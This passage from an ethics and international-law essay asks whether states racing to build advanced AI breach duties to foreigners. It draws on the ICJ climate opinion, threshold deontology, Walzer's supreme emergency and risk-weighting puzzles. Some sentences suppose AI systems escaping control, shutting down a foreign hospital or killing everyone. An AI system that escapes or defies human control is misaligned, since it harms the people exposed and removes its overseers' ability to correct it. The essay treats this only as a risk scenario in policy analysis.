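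This duty makes the distinction between doing and allowing harm less important in law than in ethics. The ICJ said that a state might breach its duties by subsidizing fossil fuels or licensing exploration for them, but also that it may be responsible for failing to limit private companies' emissions. A government that declines to regulate therefore can't defend itself just by saying that it did nothing.

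Two months before the opinion, Sourgens argued in *Climate Prevention* (2025) that a duty based on wrongful injury could not work for climate change, because international law does not treat emitting as wrongful. The court partly answered him by saying that the wrong is failing to meet the duties to protect the climate, not emitting itself. By the same reasoning, it could be lawful to build advanced AI but unlawful to build it carelessly.

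### Many contributors and an uncertain chain of causes

The ICJ held that a state can breach its duty even if no harm follows, so a complainant needs to prove causation only to get compensation. The link between the breach and the damage must then be "sufficiently direct and certain". The court rejected some governments' argument that nobody could trace a particular harm to a particular country's emissions, and it also rejected other governments' request to presume the link.

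Suppose a heat wave kills people in Pakistan. A claimant would first have to show that climate change contributed to the heat wave, which scientists can often do. The claimant would then have to show how much of the damage a particular state's wrongful conduct caused, which is harder. The court said that this causal link is weaker than for local pollution but not impossible to prove. Caroline Foster (2025), a law professor, sees this as outlining how future claims could be made.

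A state also cannot defend itself by pointing to the number of other emitters. A country that suffers damage may bring a claim against one responsible state without suing the others, and a court can divide the responsibility among them. EJIL: Talk!'s *Apportioning Historical Responsibility After the ICJ's Climate Advisory Opinion* (2026) discusses how to do this in practice. The ICJ added that states owe these duties to the whole international community, so even a country that has suffered no damage may object to a breach.

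The ICJ's advisory opinion on climate change is not binding, but in May 2026 the UN General Assembly called it "an authoritative contribution to the clarification of existing international law", as Le Moli's *The Right to Health in the Age of Climate Accountability* (2026) reports. The resolution passed by 141 votes to 8, with 28 abstentions, according to IISD's *UN Initiates Follow-up to ICJ Opinion on Climate Change* (2026), and the United States and Russia voted against it. The campaign group Climate Rights International (2026) complained that the resolution's follow-up process may not assess whether states comply or decide who is responsible.

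### Proposals to apply the rule to AI

Lawyers, including Coco and Dias (2023) in *'Handle with Care'*, had begun to apply due diligence to AI before the climate opinion. In the most ambitious proposal, *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) argue that international law already requires states to regulate AI because it might kill everyone.

They rely first on the precautionary principle, under which states should not wait for scientific certainty before acting against serious or irreversible threats. Small island states made the same point about the climate in 1991, when Vanuatu's ambassador said of conclusive proof, "The proof, we fear, will kill us." They also rely on the human right to life. Human rights bodies have held that governments must protect people from dangers created by private companies or even natural disasters, and that this duty can extend to people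 across a border.

The argument for precaution is persuasive, but its legal basis is disputed. Druzin and colleagues themselves cite a scholar who thinks the precautionary principle in general international law covers only the environment, and a 2006 trade panel that found no authoritative ruling on whether the principle binds all states. The human rights argument is also harder to apply to the two leading countries, because China has signed but never ratified the main treaty on civil and political rights, and the United States denies that the treaty protects people outside its territory.

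Just Security has good reason to call the duty to prevent cross-border harm from AI agents only arguable. Governments in UN discussions have treated due diligence in cyberspace as a voluntary norm, and an AI system that shuts down a foreign hospital looks more like a cyberattack than like pollution. But the Albanian case did not concern the environment, so the idea that a state must not knowingly let its territory become a source of harm is broader than the rule on fumes.

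If the duty does apply to AI, existing national rules could help define it. The ICJ accepts that both binding and non-binding standards can show how much care a state should take. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* notes that California, New York and China all require companies to report serious AI incidents, in New York's case within about 72 hours. OpenAI took four weeks to tell Australia about the Medicare breach. But the reporting rules mostly require companies to inform authorities at home. Within months of the 1986 Chernobyl accident, governments agreed on a treaty requiring them to notify other countries that a nuclear accident might affect. A similar treaty for AI would be a modest first step.

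Proving causation may be harder for AI than for the climate. Marques (2026) warns in *Artificial Intelligence Causation and State Responsibility in Cyberspace* that the internal workings of AI models are often difficult to follow. Investigators might know that a system caused a blackout without knowing whether more testing would have prevented it. Under the ICJ's reasoning, that uncertainty would make compensation harder to win, but it would not stop a country from complaining that the racing state had skipped the tests.

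Due diligence also leaves a gap, since a state that takes every reasonable precaution may still cause a disaster and owe nothing. According to a United Nations account, the UN's International Law Commission spent decades on harm from lawful activities and in 2006 completed principles on who should bear the loss. Under these principles, victims should receive prompt compensation without having to prove that the operator was at fault. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, finds that scholars of responsible AI have paid much less attention to compensation than to prevention.

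A new treaty could avoid some of these disputes. The foundation ICT4Peace (2026) proposes binding rules that cover only the most capable systems, and only the risks of loss of control and of misuse in biological, cyber or military attacks. National governments would decide nearly everything else. ICT4Peace thinks countries without frontier AI will sign only if the treaty also gives them access to the technology. Access would partly address the complaint that these countries share the danger but not the benefits. But the treaty would barely reduce the risk unless the racing states joined.

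The rule applies more easily to the emissions from AI data centers. *Extraterritorial Environmental Accountability of AI Data Centers via Transboundary Harm* attributes 21.4 million tons of carbon dioxide to 247 projects in their first year and treats these emissions as harm shifted across borders. By Bressler's figure, they would cause about 4,800 deaths by 2100. A government might therefore have a clearer legal duty to limit a data center's carbon dioxide than to prevent the AI inside it from escaping.

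Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. Neither the United States nor China accepts the ICJ's general authority to hear cases against it, so a country like Peru probably couldn't sue either of them there over an AI race. The General Assembly could ask the court for an advisory opinion on AI, as it did on the climate after a campaign led by Vanuatu, and the racing states could not veto the request.

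### Emissions and AI risk compared

The evidence of harm is much stronger for emissions than for an AI race. Emissions already contribute to deadly heat waves, while nobody knows whether an AI race adds a 1 in 20 risk of catastrophe, a 1 in 1,000 risk or none. This makes the case against racing weaker than the case against emitting. It is weaker still on the ex post view, because climate change is almost certain to kill many people over the coming decades, while the AI catastrophe in the illustration would probably never happen. Precaution reduces the difference but doesn't remove it, since a government has more reason to act against a danger it can measure.

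The small number of contributors generally strengthens the case against racing. Nearly everyone emits some greenhouse gas, but only a few companies in a few countries can build the most advanced AI, so each has far more control over the total risk. The replaceability defense is a partial exception, because a state that stops racing may find that its rival builds the same system, whereas a ton of carbon dioxide adds to the warming whatever other countries do. It is also harder to say what share of AI risk each state has caused, because scientists can estimate every country's past emissions but have no similar record for AI.

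Neither climate change nor an AI catastrophe is easy to reverse. The ICJ quoted climate scientists' finding that many effects of warming will last for centuries or millennia. But warming is gradual, so governments can see the damage growing, build sea walls and change their policies. They could not learn from an AI catastrophe that killed everyone. The case against racing is therefore stronger where extinction or permanent loss of control is at stake than where an accident might shut down a power grid for a week. Engineers could restore the grid far sooner than anyone could restore a melted ice sheet.

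A country that emits too much can also, at least in principle, remove carbon dioxide from the air afterward. Nobody can recall a model once criminals have downloaded it, just as no government could gather up nuclear fallout. A racing state can reduce some risks in advance, for example by protecting hospitals, but for the worst risks it has no equivalent of removing carbon dioxide. This strengthens the case against racing, though less than it would if emitters actually offset most of what they emit.

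Racing could benefit the people it puts at risk more than emitting does. Farmers in Bangladesh gain something from other countries' factories, through trade and new medicines, but much of the benefit of a flight or a large car goes to the person who uses it. A drug that AI discovers could help everyone with the disease, and copying the formula costs almost nothing. This makes the case against racing weaker than the case against emitting, but only if the state shares such discoveries widely and foreigners would have received them much later without a race.

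The strongest reason to judge racing less harshly than emitting is that states may race to defend themselves. A country that cut its emissions might lose some income, but it would rarely risk being conquered. A racing state may have good reason to fear for its freedom, and to that extent the case against it is weaker. Few people would tell a country facing invasion to stop using its tanks because they burn fuel. But that country could not use its tanks to excuse the emissions from all its cars, and a government that needs AI to defend itself can't use that need to excuse every system its companies rush to sell.

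## How large a harm must be before partiality or the constraint yields

Suppose a navy ship can rescue 10 compatriots from one sinking ferry or more foreigners from another, but can't reach both in time. Many people would let the crew save the compatriots if there were 12 foreigners, but almost nobody would if there were 1,000. At some number in between, so many foreigners would die that the crew may no longer favor its own people.

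Now suppose the ship can reach its compatriots only by ramming a fishing boat, which would drown the foreigner on board. Most people would forbid this even if it saved all 10. They might allow it if the ship were carrying the only vaccine against a plague about to kill a million people at home, because the disaster would be large enough to permit something normally forbidden.

Opponents of racing appeal to the limit on partiality when they say that no benefit to one country could justify endangering billions elsewhere. Supporters appeal to the limit on the rule against harming foreigners when they say that conquest by a tyranny would be too terrible for the usual rules to apply. Both sides can be right about the same race, so a way of combining the limits is useful.

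### Two weights and a threshold

Let B be the number of compatriots' lives that racing would save on average, and H the number of foreigners it would kill on average. The weight k is how much a compatriot's life counts compared with a foreigner's. The weight m is how much more a death counts if the state causes it than if the state allows it. A state that only had to choose whom to rescue could favor its own people as long as kB was greater than H. A state that causes the foreign deaths may go ahead only if

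kB > mH.

The threshold T is the number of deaths the state must avert for the constraint to yield, at which point m falls to 1. If racing also saved foreigners, their lives would count on the left side with a weight of 1. *Law, Economics, and Morality*, a book on building moral constraints into economic models, similarly proposes mathematical functions for deciding when a constraint yields.

Suppose a state fears that a rival that wins the race might attack and kill 20 million of the state's citizens. Racing cuts the chance of an attack from 25% to 15%, which saves 2 million lives on average. It also adds 3 percentage points to the chance of an accident that would kill 100 million people abroad and, for simplicity, nobody at home. That is 3 million foreign deaths on average. Let k be 2, m be 10 and T be 10 million.

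If the state were only choosing whom to rescue, it could save the 2 million compatriots instead of the 3 million foreigners, because the compatriots count as 4 million. But racing causes the foreign deaths, so they count as 30 million and the state may not race. The 2 million lives it expects to save are too few to reach T. The table changes the figures and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Weighted gain at home (millions) | Weighted harm abroad (millions) | May the state race? |
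|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 30 | No |
| Stronger partiality (k = 10) | 20 | 30 | No |
| Weaker constraint (m = 2) | 4 | 6 | No |
| Constraint lifted (m = 1) | 4 | 3 | Yes |
| Constraint lifted, no partiality (m = 1, k = 1) | 2 | 3 | No |
| Racing cuts the risk of attack by 20 points | 8 | 30 | No |
| Racing adds 0.3 points of accident risk | 4 | 3 | Yes |

Whether the state may race depends only on the ratio of k to m. If m is 10, k would have to be above 15, which would mean letting 15 foreigners drown to save one compatriot. McMahan calls absolute priority for compatriots implausibly extreme, and a weight of 15 is probably more than most nationalists would defend.

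The probabilities matter more than either weight because people disagree about them more. One informed person might put the added risk at 0.1 percentage points and another at 5, a fiftyfold difference. Whether the state has reached T also matters a great deal, because that alone cuts the weighted harm abroad from 30 million to 3 million.

Racing can still be wrong after T is reached, because the limit on partiality applies even when the constraint has yielded. If racing killed 5 million foreigners on average instead of 3 million, it would be wrong even with m at 1, because the compatriots count as only 4 million. So opponents who can show that H is greater than kB don't have to prove that a racing state does harm rather than allows it. In the earlier 1-in-1,000 illustration, with the same weights, the United States would have to save 4 million Americans on average to justify racing without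 the constraint, and 40 million with it.

In the fifth row of the table, once the constraint is lifted, partiality alone decides whether the state may kill 3 million foreigners to save 2 million of its own people. Anyone who agrees with McMahan that partiality justifies much less when people cause harm should set k close to 1 here, so the state would not be permitted to race. Partiality should not help the state reach T either. If the government counted each compatriot five times, its 2 million would count as 10 million, and it could escape the constraint just by caring more about its own people.

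### Threshold deontology

Deontologists think that some acts are wrong even if they would have the best results. Absolutists among them think nothing can make such acts right, which amounts to setting the threshold T at infinity. Immanuel Kant endorsed the saying "do justice though the world perish" (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Deontological Ethics*, 2007). Most moral dilemmas don't threaten the world, but some people on both sides of the argument about AI think this one does.

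The legal philosopher Michael Moore defends a less rigid view, threshold deontology. It holds that a person may not torture an innocent man to save two others, but may do so to save a large enough number, perhaps a thousand. Moore borrows Joseph Raz's image of water rising behind a dam until it spills over. Larry Alexander's *Deontology at the Threshold* (2000) explains that, for Moore, the constraint yields more readily to preventing horrors than to making people well off. A state racing for economic growth would therefore find it hard to reach the threshold, however rich it expected to become.

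Shelly Kagan classes anyone who accepts a constraint as a deontologist, and calls the view moderate if enough good can outweigh the constraint. Saul Smilansky objects that people who sometimes let consequences override a constraint are really pluralists. Cook (2017), in *Three Worries about Moderate Deontology*, answers that the name "deontologist" fits only if the threshold for overriding the constraint is high. He cites Thomas Nagel's suggestion that deliberately killing an innocent person might be permissible to prevent fifty deaths. A government that dropped the constraint whenever its security advisers were worried would not have seriously accepted it.

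Samantha Brennan points out that the threshold depends on the wrong involved, since it takes much more to justify killing a person than punching him in the nose. She also restricts which considerations can count toward overriding a right. Moore and Brennan have both applied thresholds to permissions as well as prohibitions. A person who may normally put her own projects or family first may no longer do so if the results for others become awful enough. Under this limit, the navy crew may not leave 1,000 foreigners to drown.

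### Is any threshold arbitrary?

Anthony Ellis imagines terrorists who will blow up a plane carrying 400 people unless we murder someone. Threshold deontologists say that the murder would be wrong if it saved one person and right if it saved 400, so it must become right somewhere in between. Ellis thinks any threshold they choose would be arbitrary, because the wrongness of murder and the badness of deaths have no common scale. Alexander makes the same objection.

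Cook replies that a threshold can be a range. Perhaps murdering one person to save fewer than 50 is wrong, murdering one to save more than 100 is required, and either choice is permissible in between. He would locate the range by asking what ordinary people think. In an AI race, citizens of the racing state would probably choose a lower threshold than Peruvians would, so a fair survey would have to include the people at risk.

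*The Rationality of Threshold Deontology* (2018) addresses Alexander's charge that thresholds don't belong in deontology and are added to save it from counterexamples. One answer is that when duties conflict, the more stringent one should prevail, and the duty to prevent a disaster becomes more stringent as the disaster grows. The same principle then explains why the constraint holds below the threshold and yields above it.

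Inexact thresholds are common elsewhere. A country needs a minimum driving age, for example, even though nobody becomes a safe driver on a particular birthday. Scale is a more serious problem for a threshold in an AI race. If T were 1,000 deaths, as it might be for torturing one person, nearly every national security decision would reach it, and m would protect almost no one abroad. A threshold for acts that may kill millions has to be much higher.

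Some deontologists therefore use a sliding scale, on which the threshold rises with the seriousness of the wrong. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, drawing on Amartya Sen, this view may give the same verdicts as a form of consequentialism that puts extra weight on what the agent does. In the formula, setting T at ten times H in every case would have the same effect as setting m at 10. T adds something distinct only if it marks a special kind of disaster and not just a large number of deaths.

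### Paradoxes near the threshold

Alexander also argues that thresholds lead to strange results. Suppose the police may torture one innocent person if at least 100 lives are at stake. A terrorist has hidden a bomb near 99 hostages, and torturing his innocent mother would make him reveal where they are. The police are not allowed to torture her, because only 99 lives are at stake. But if they first lure a man in a wheelchair close to the bomb, the number rises to 100, and they may torture her to save everyone, including the man they lured.

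Cook answers that luring the man was wrong in itself, because the police used him to make the torture permissible. By the same reasoning, a government facing a danger just short of T couldn't provoke its rival into posing a larger threat and then claim that the constraint no longer applied. States often provoke their rivals unintentionally, as in a security dilemma. The formula accounts for this because B is the difference racing makes, so B is smaller if racing makes the rival more likely to attack.

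In another of Alexander's cases, there are 100 hostages, so the police start torturing the mother. When the terrorist reveals where one hostage is, only 99 lives are still at stake, and it seems that the police must stop, having tortured a woman to save one person. Cook thinks they should judge the torture as a single course of action that will save all 100. A state that reached T could similarly continue a race that had already removed part of the danger. But this reasoning wouldn't justify continuing after the danger had ended for some other reason, as the American bomb program did after Germany surrendered.

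Alexander's last case involves two innocent siblings of the terrorist. The police may torture one sibling, but not both, to save 100 people. They torture both because they don't know whether torturing one will be enough. It is hard to say which sibling they wronged. Two allies could create the same puzzle if each raced to meet a threat large enough to justify only one race. They can avoid it by agreeing which of them will build the system. If they could have agreed but didn't, foreigners have a complaint against both.

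### Supreme emergency

The best-known threshold for states comes from Michael Walzer's *Just and Unjust Wars* (1977). Walzer thinks armies may attack civilians only in a "supreme emergency", a phrase he takes from Winston Churchill. Primoratz (2011) explains in *Civilian Immunity, Supreme Emergency, and Moral Disaster* that the threat must be imminent and morally catastrophic, and attacking civilians must be the only hope of preventing it. Walzer's example is Britain's bombing of German cities, which began when Britain seemed to be the last obstacle to Nazi rule over most of Europe. He thinks the early bombing was justified, though also a crime, but that most of the later bombing was unjustified because it soon became clear that Germany would not win.

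An ordinary defeat, in which a country loses territory or pays reparations, is not what Walzer calls a supreme emergency. So a country that would lose only exports or influence by losing an AI race can't claim one, while a country facing extermination or something like slavery might. Supporters of racing can reply that Walzer discusses the deliberate killing of civilians, whereas a racing state doesn't aim at anyone's death. A somewhat lesser disaster might therefore justify racing.

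They have more trouble showing that the threat is imminent. They can answer that a state that waits until its rival has a decisive strategic advantage has waited too long. This is a good reason not to require that an attack be about to happen, but it also turns an exception for desperate moments into a permission that could last as long as the race does. *Reconsidering "Supreme Emergencies"* (Lund 2011) defends Walzer partly on the ground that his exception is tightly limited, and that defense would not cover an exception lasting ten years.

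Brian Orend thinks that killing civilians in a supreme emergency remains wrong, but that extreme fear may excuse it, as it might excuse a man who grabs a bystander to shield himself from a murderer. Primoratz replies that governments don't make such decisions in instinctive panic. Churchill's government discussed the bombing in committees and had time to weigh the alternatives. Governments in an AI race have years to weigh theirs, so the excuse is even weaker for them. Primoratz sets a stricter threshold than Walzer and holds that deliberately killing civilians is almost absolutely wrong.

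### Whether a threat to one state is enough

Walzer thinks a threat to a single country can be a supreme emergency, though he says so with "hesitation and worry". He writes that a world in which whole peoples are sometimes massacred would be unbearable, and that the survival and freedom of political communities are the highest values of international society.

Daniel Statman objects that Walzer's supreme emergency exemption can't be a simple case of choosing the lesser evil. Benbaji (2010), in *Dehumanization, Lesser Evil and the Supreme Emergency Exemption*, illustrates the objection with a small, decent state that a large, evil one is about to exterminate. The small state can save itself only with weapons that would kill more innocent people than it has citizens, and Walzer's view seems to allow it to use them. Statman thinks only self-defense could explain such a permission, but he rejects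 that explanation too, because a German street cleaner or child was not responsible for the Nazi threat.

Benbaji tries to defend Walzer by arguing that killers do something worse than ordinary murder when they deny that their victims have any moral worth and think they are doing good by destroying them. Preventing the extermination of the small state might therefore matter more than avoiding the deaths of two million innocent people in the large one. If he is right, T can depend on the kind of disaster, as it must to have any independent role. But his argument applies much more clearly to genocide than to foreign control of a country's laws or economy.

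It also does not clearly permit a state to endanger countries that threaten nobody. Benbaji notes that on Statman's account the United States may not divert an asteroid from New York to Libya, even to save hundreds of thousands of New Yorkers. Walzer's example concerned civilians in an enemy state, but Peruvians in an AI race are more like the Libyans, because their country threatens nobody.

Walzer's appeal to the value of political communities also counts against a state that risks a global catastrophe, because other countries, such as Peru, are political communities too. If racing adds a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected loss is 0.193 of the United Nations' 193 member states. To save as many communities in expectation, racing would have to cut the chance of the state's own destruction by 19.3 percentage points. This count is crude, since it gives Tuvalu as much weight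 as India, but anyone who defends the risk by appealing to the value of political communities has to give the others some weight.

*Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"* asks whether a country's enemies could claim the same exemption. In an AI race, they probably would. If two rivals each sincerely believed the other would destroy it, both would set the constraint aside, and bystander nations would bear the added risk from both. So although a threat to one state might sometimes justify harm to others, the state would need better evidence of that threat than its own fear.

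### The two skiers

The formula multiplies deaths by probabilities, but many deontologists doubt that constraints work that way. An absolutist who forbids every act with any chance of killing an innocent person forbids almost everything, while a ban on only those acts certain to kill one would rule out almost nothing. It seems natural to set the limit at some probability in between.

Tarsney's *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists* describes a famous problem for such limits, raised by Jackson and Smith in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*. Two skiers are each about to trigger an avalanche that will kill ten people. You can save each group only by shooting the skier who endangers it. You may kill a skier who is trying to murder people, but not one who is unaware of the danger, and you aren't sure which kind each skier is.

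Suppose you may shoot if the chance that you will kill an innocent person is below 10%, and each of two skiers has an independent 9% chance of being innocent. Each shot is permitted on its own. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is about 17%, so you may not shoot both. Jackson and Smith add that you might be able to kill both with a single bullet. It would be odd if you were allowed to shoot them with two bullets but not with one.

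Tarsney shows that, in simple cases, a morally risky act is forbidden if it is at least 50% likely to break a constraint. His argument compares options without adding up their values. For example, a ticket that pays $2 if a coin lands tails is better than one that pays $1 if it lands heads, because it gives the same chance of winning at least $1 and a better chance of winning $2. He admits that this limit is too lax for serious wrongs, since a judge shouldn't punish someone who is 49% likely to be innocent, but he offers it as a minimum that others can make stricter. It would have to be much stricter for an AI race.

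He answers the problem of the two skiers by judging each choice separately, even if you carry out both with one bullet. The drawback is that if you could only shoot both or neither, you would have to let all twenty people die. Applied to AI, his answer would let a government approve any number of risky systems one at a time but not as a package. This seems worse than in the original case, because each skier faces only one bullet, while a farmer in Peru faces the danger from every system.

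Seth Lazar instead gives wrongs a finite weight and multiplies it by their probability. Tarsney thinks this gives up most of what makes deontology distinctive, but it does handle the skiers consistently. If killing an innocent person counts as 50 deaths, a 9% chance of it counts as 4.5, which is less than the ten lives saved. Shooting both skiers doubles both figures, so the verdict stays the same however many bullets you use.

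*Risky Killing* (Lazar 2017) adds that killing an innocent person is worse if the killer took a bigger risk of doing so, because this shows greater disrespect and makes people less secure. If so, m should be higher for a state that accepts a 5% risk of catastrophe than for one that accepts 0.1%. But the state must then base m on the risk of the whole race, since otherwise it could lower m by dividing the race into small steps.

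Yoaav Isaacs proposes a stricter rule, under which a person may take a morally risky option only if she knows that it won't break a constraint. Few governments could claim to know that about an AI system they had rushed, though a cautious government might not know it either.

Uncertainty can also weaken the case for having a constraint. *The Best Argument Against Deontology Is About Suitcases* discusses a case from Kacper Kowalczyk. A train will kill two people unless someone pushes a third off a bridge in front of it. All three are inside suitcases, and nobody knows who is where. Pushing the suitcase on the bridge lowers each person's chance of death from two-thirds to one-third, so all three have reason to want the push. This suggests m should shrink if racing lowers the overall risk to each foreigner. The argument doesn't help the state in the worked example, because the people abroad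 face only the risk of an accident and have nothing to gain.

### Expected or actual harm, one decision or many

In the worked example, an attack would kill 20 million people, which is more than T, but racing would save only 2 million on average, which is less than T. The constraint therefore yields, and the state may race, if T applies to the size of the attack but not if it applies to the average number of lives saved.

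Frank Jackson's case of a doctor, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty*, shows why probabilities have to be considered. Jill's patient has a minor skin complaint. Drug A will probably relieve it. One of drugs B and C would cure it completely and the other would kill him, but Jill can't tell which. She should clearly prescribe drug A, although she knows that another drug would turn out better. A government also has to decide by what it can know beforehand. If only the size of a possible attack mattered, any government could escape the constraint by imagining a large enough attack.

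Expected deaths alone aren't a good standard either. A 1% chance that a rival would kill everyone means 83 million expected deaths, far above T, even though the disaster will almost certainly not happen. Nagel suggests keeping to the constraint unless the reasons for breaking it are "overpoweringly weighty and extremely certain". That is probably too strict for a danger that grows slowly, but breaking the constraint should still require both a huge threatened disaster and a substantial chance that racing would prevent it.

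Whether a state reaches T may also depend on how it divides its decisions. Suppose the race in the example consists of 20 releases that each save 100,000 compatriots and kill 150,000 foreigners on average. If T were 1 million, no single release would reach it, but the whole race would. A supporter of racing can fairly reply that no single battle saves a country either, and that governments have to judge a war as a whole. But a state that justifies the whole program by the danger of conquest also has to add up the risks of all 20 releases, rather than defend each one by how little risk it adds.

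### Speculative catastrophes on both sides

Supporters of racing fear that a rival with superintelligence would rule the world forever, and opponents fear that a rushed system would escape control and kill everyone. Suppose racing cuts the chance of permanent tyranny by half a percentage point and adds half a point to the chance of extinction. Racing looks attractive if the government counts only the risk of tyranny. If it counts both risks, racing does no good overall unless tyranny would be worse than extinction. If it ignores both as too unlikely, it has to justify racing by more ordinary dangers.

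Barrington (2022), in *Deontological decision theory*, examines the idea that people may ignore very small chances of doing wrong. One problem he considers is that the result can depend on how someone divides up the possibilities. A government that ignored any chance below 1% could split a 2% risk of catastrophe into four risks of 0.5%, from an engineered disease, a cyberattack, an accidental war and a system that escapes, and ignore them all. If it treated conquest by its rival as a single 2% risk, it would unfairly count that risk while ignoring an equally likely catastrophe.

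The government needs to apply the same standard of evidence to both dangers, but it can assign them different probabilities. If its rival had recently invaded two neighbors, for example, it could reasonably take the danger of conquest more seriously than a danger known only from theory. If its own engineers had twice lost control of a system in testing, it should take the danger of losing control more seriously instead. Officials who want to race may find it hard to apply the same standard to both.

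The same standard applies to other countries. If a 1% chance of conquest allowed a racing state to endanger foreigners, a 1% chance of extinction would allow those foreigners to endanger the racing state's civilians. A threatened government could then cut power to a city to stop its data center, knowing that some hospital patients would die. Few people in that city would accept a 1% forecast as a justification, and Peruvians have as much reason to reject one.
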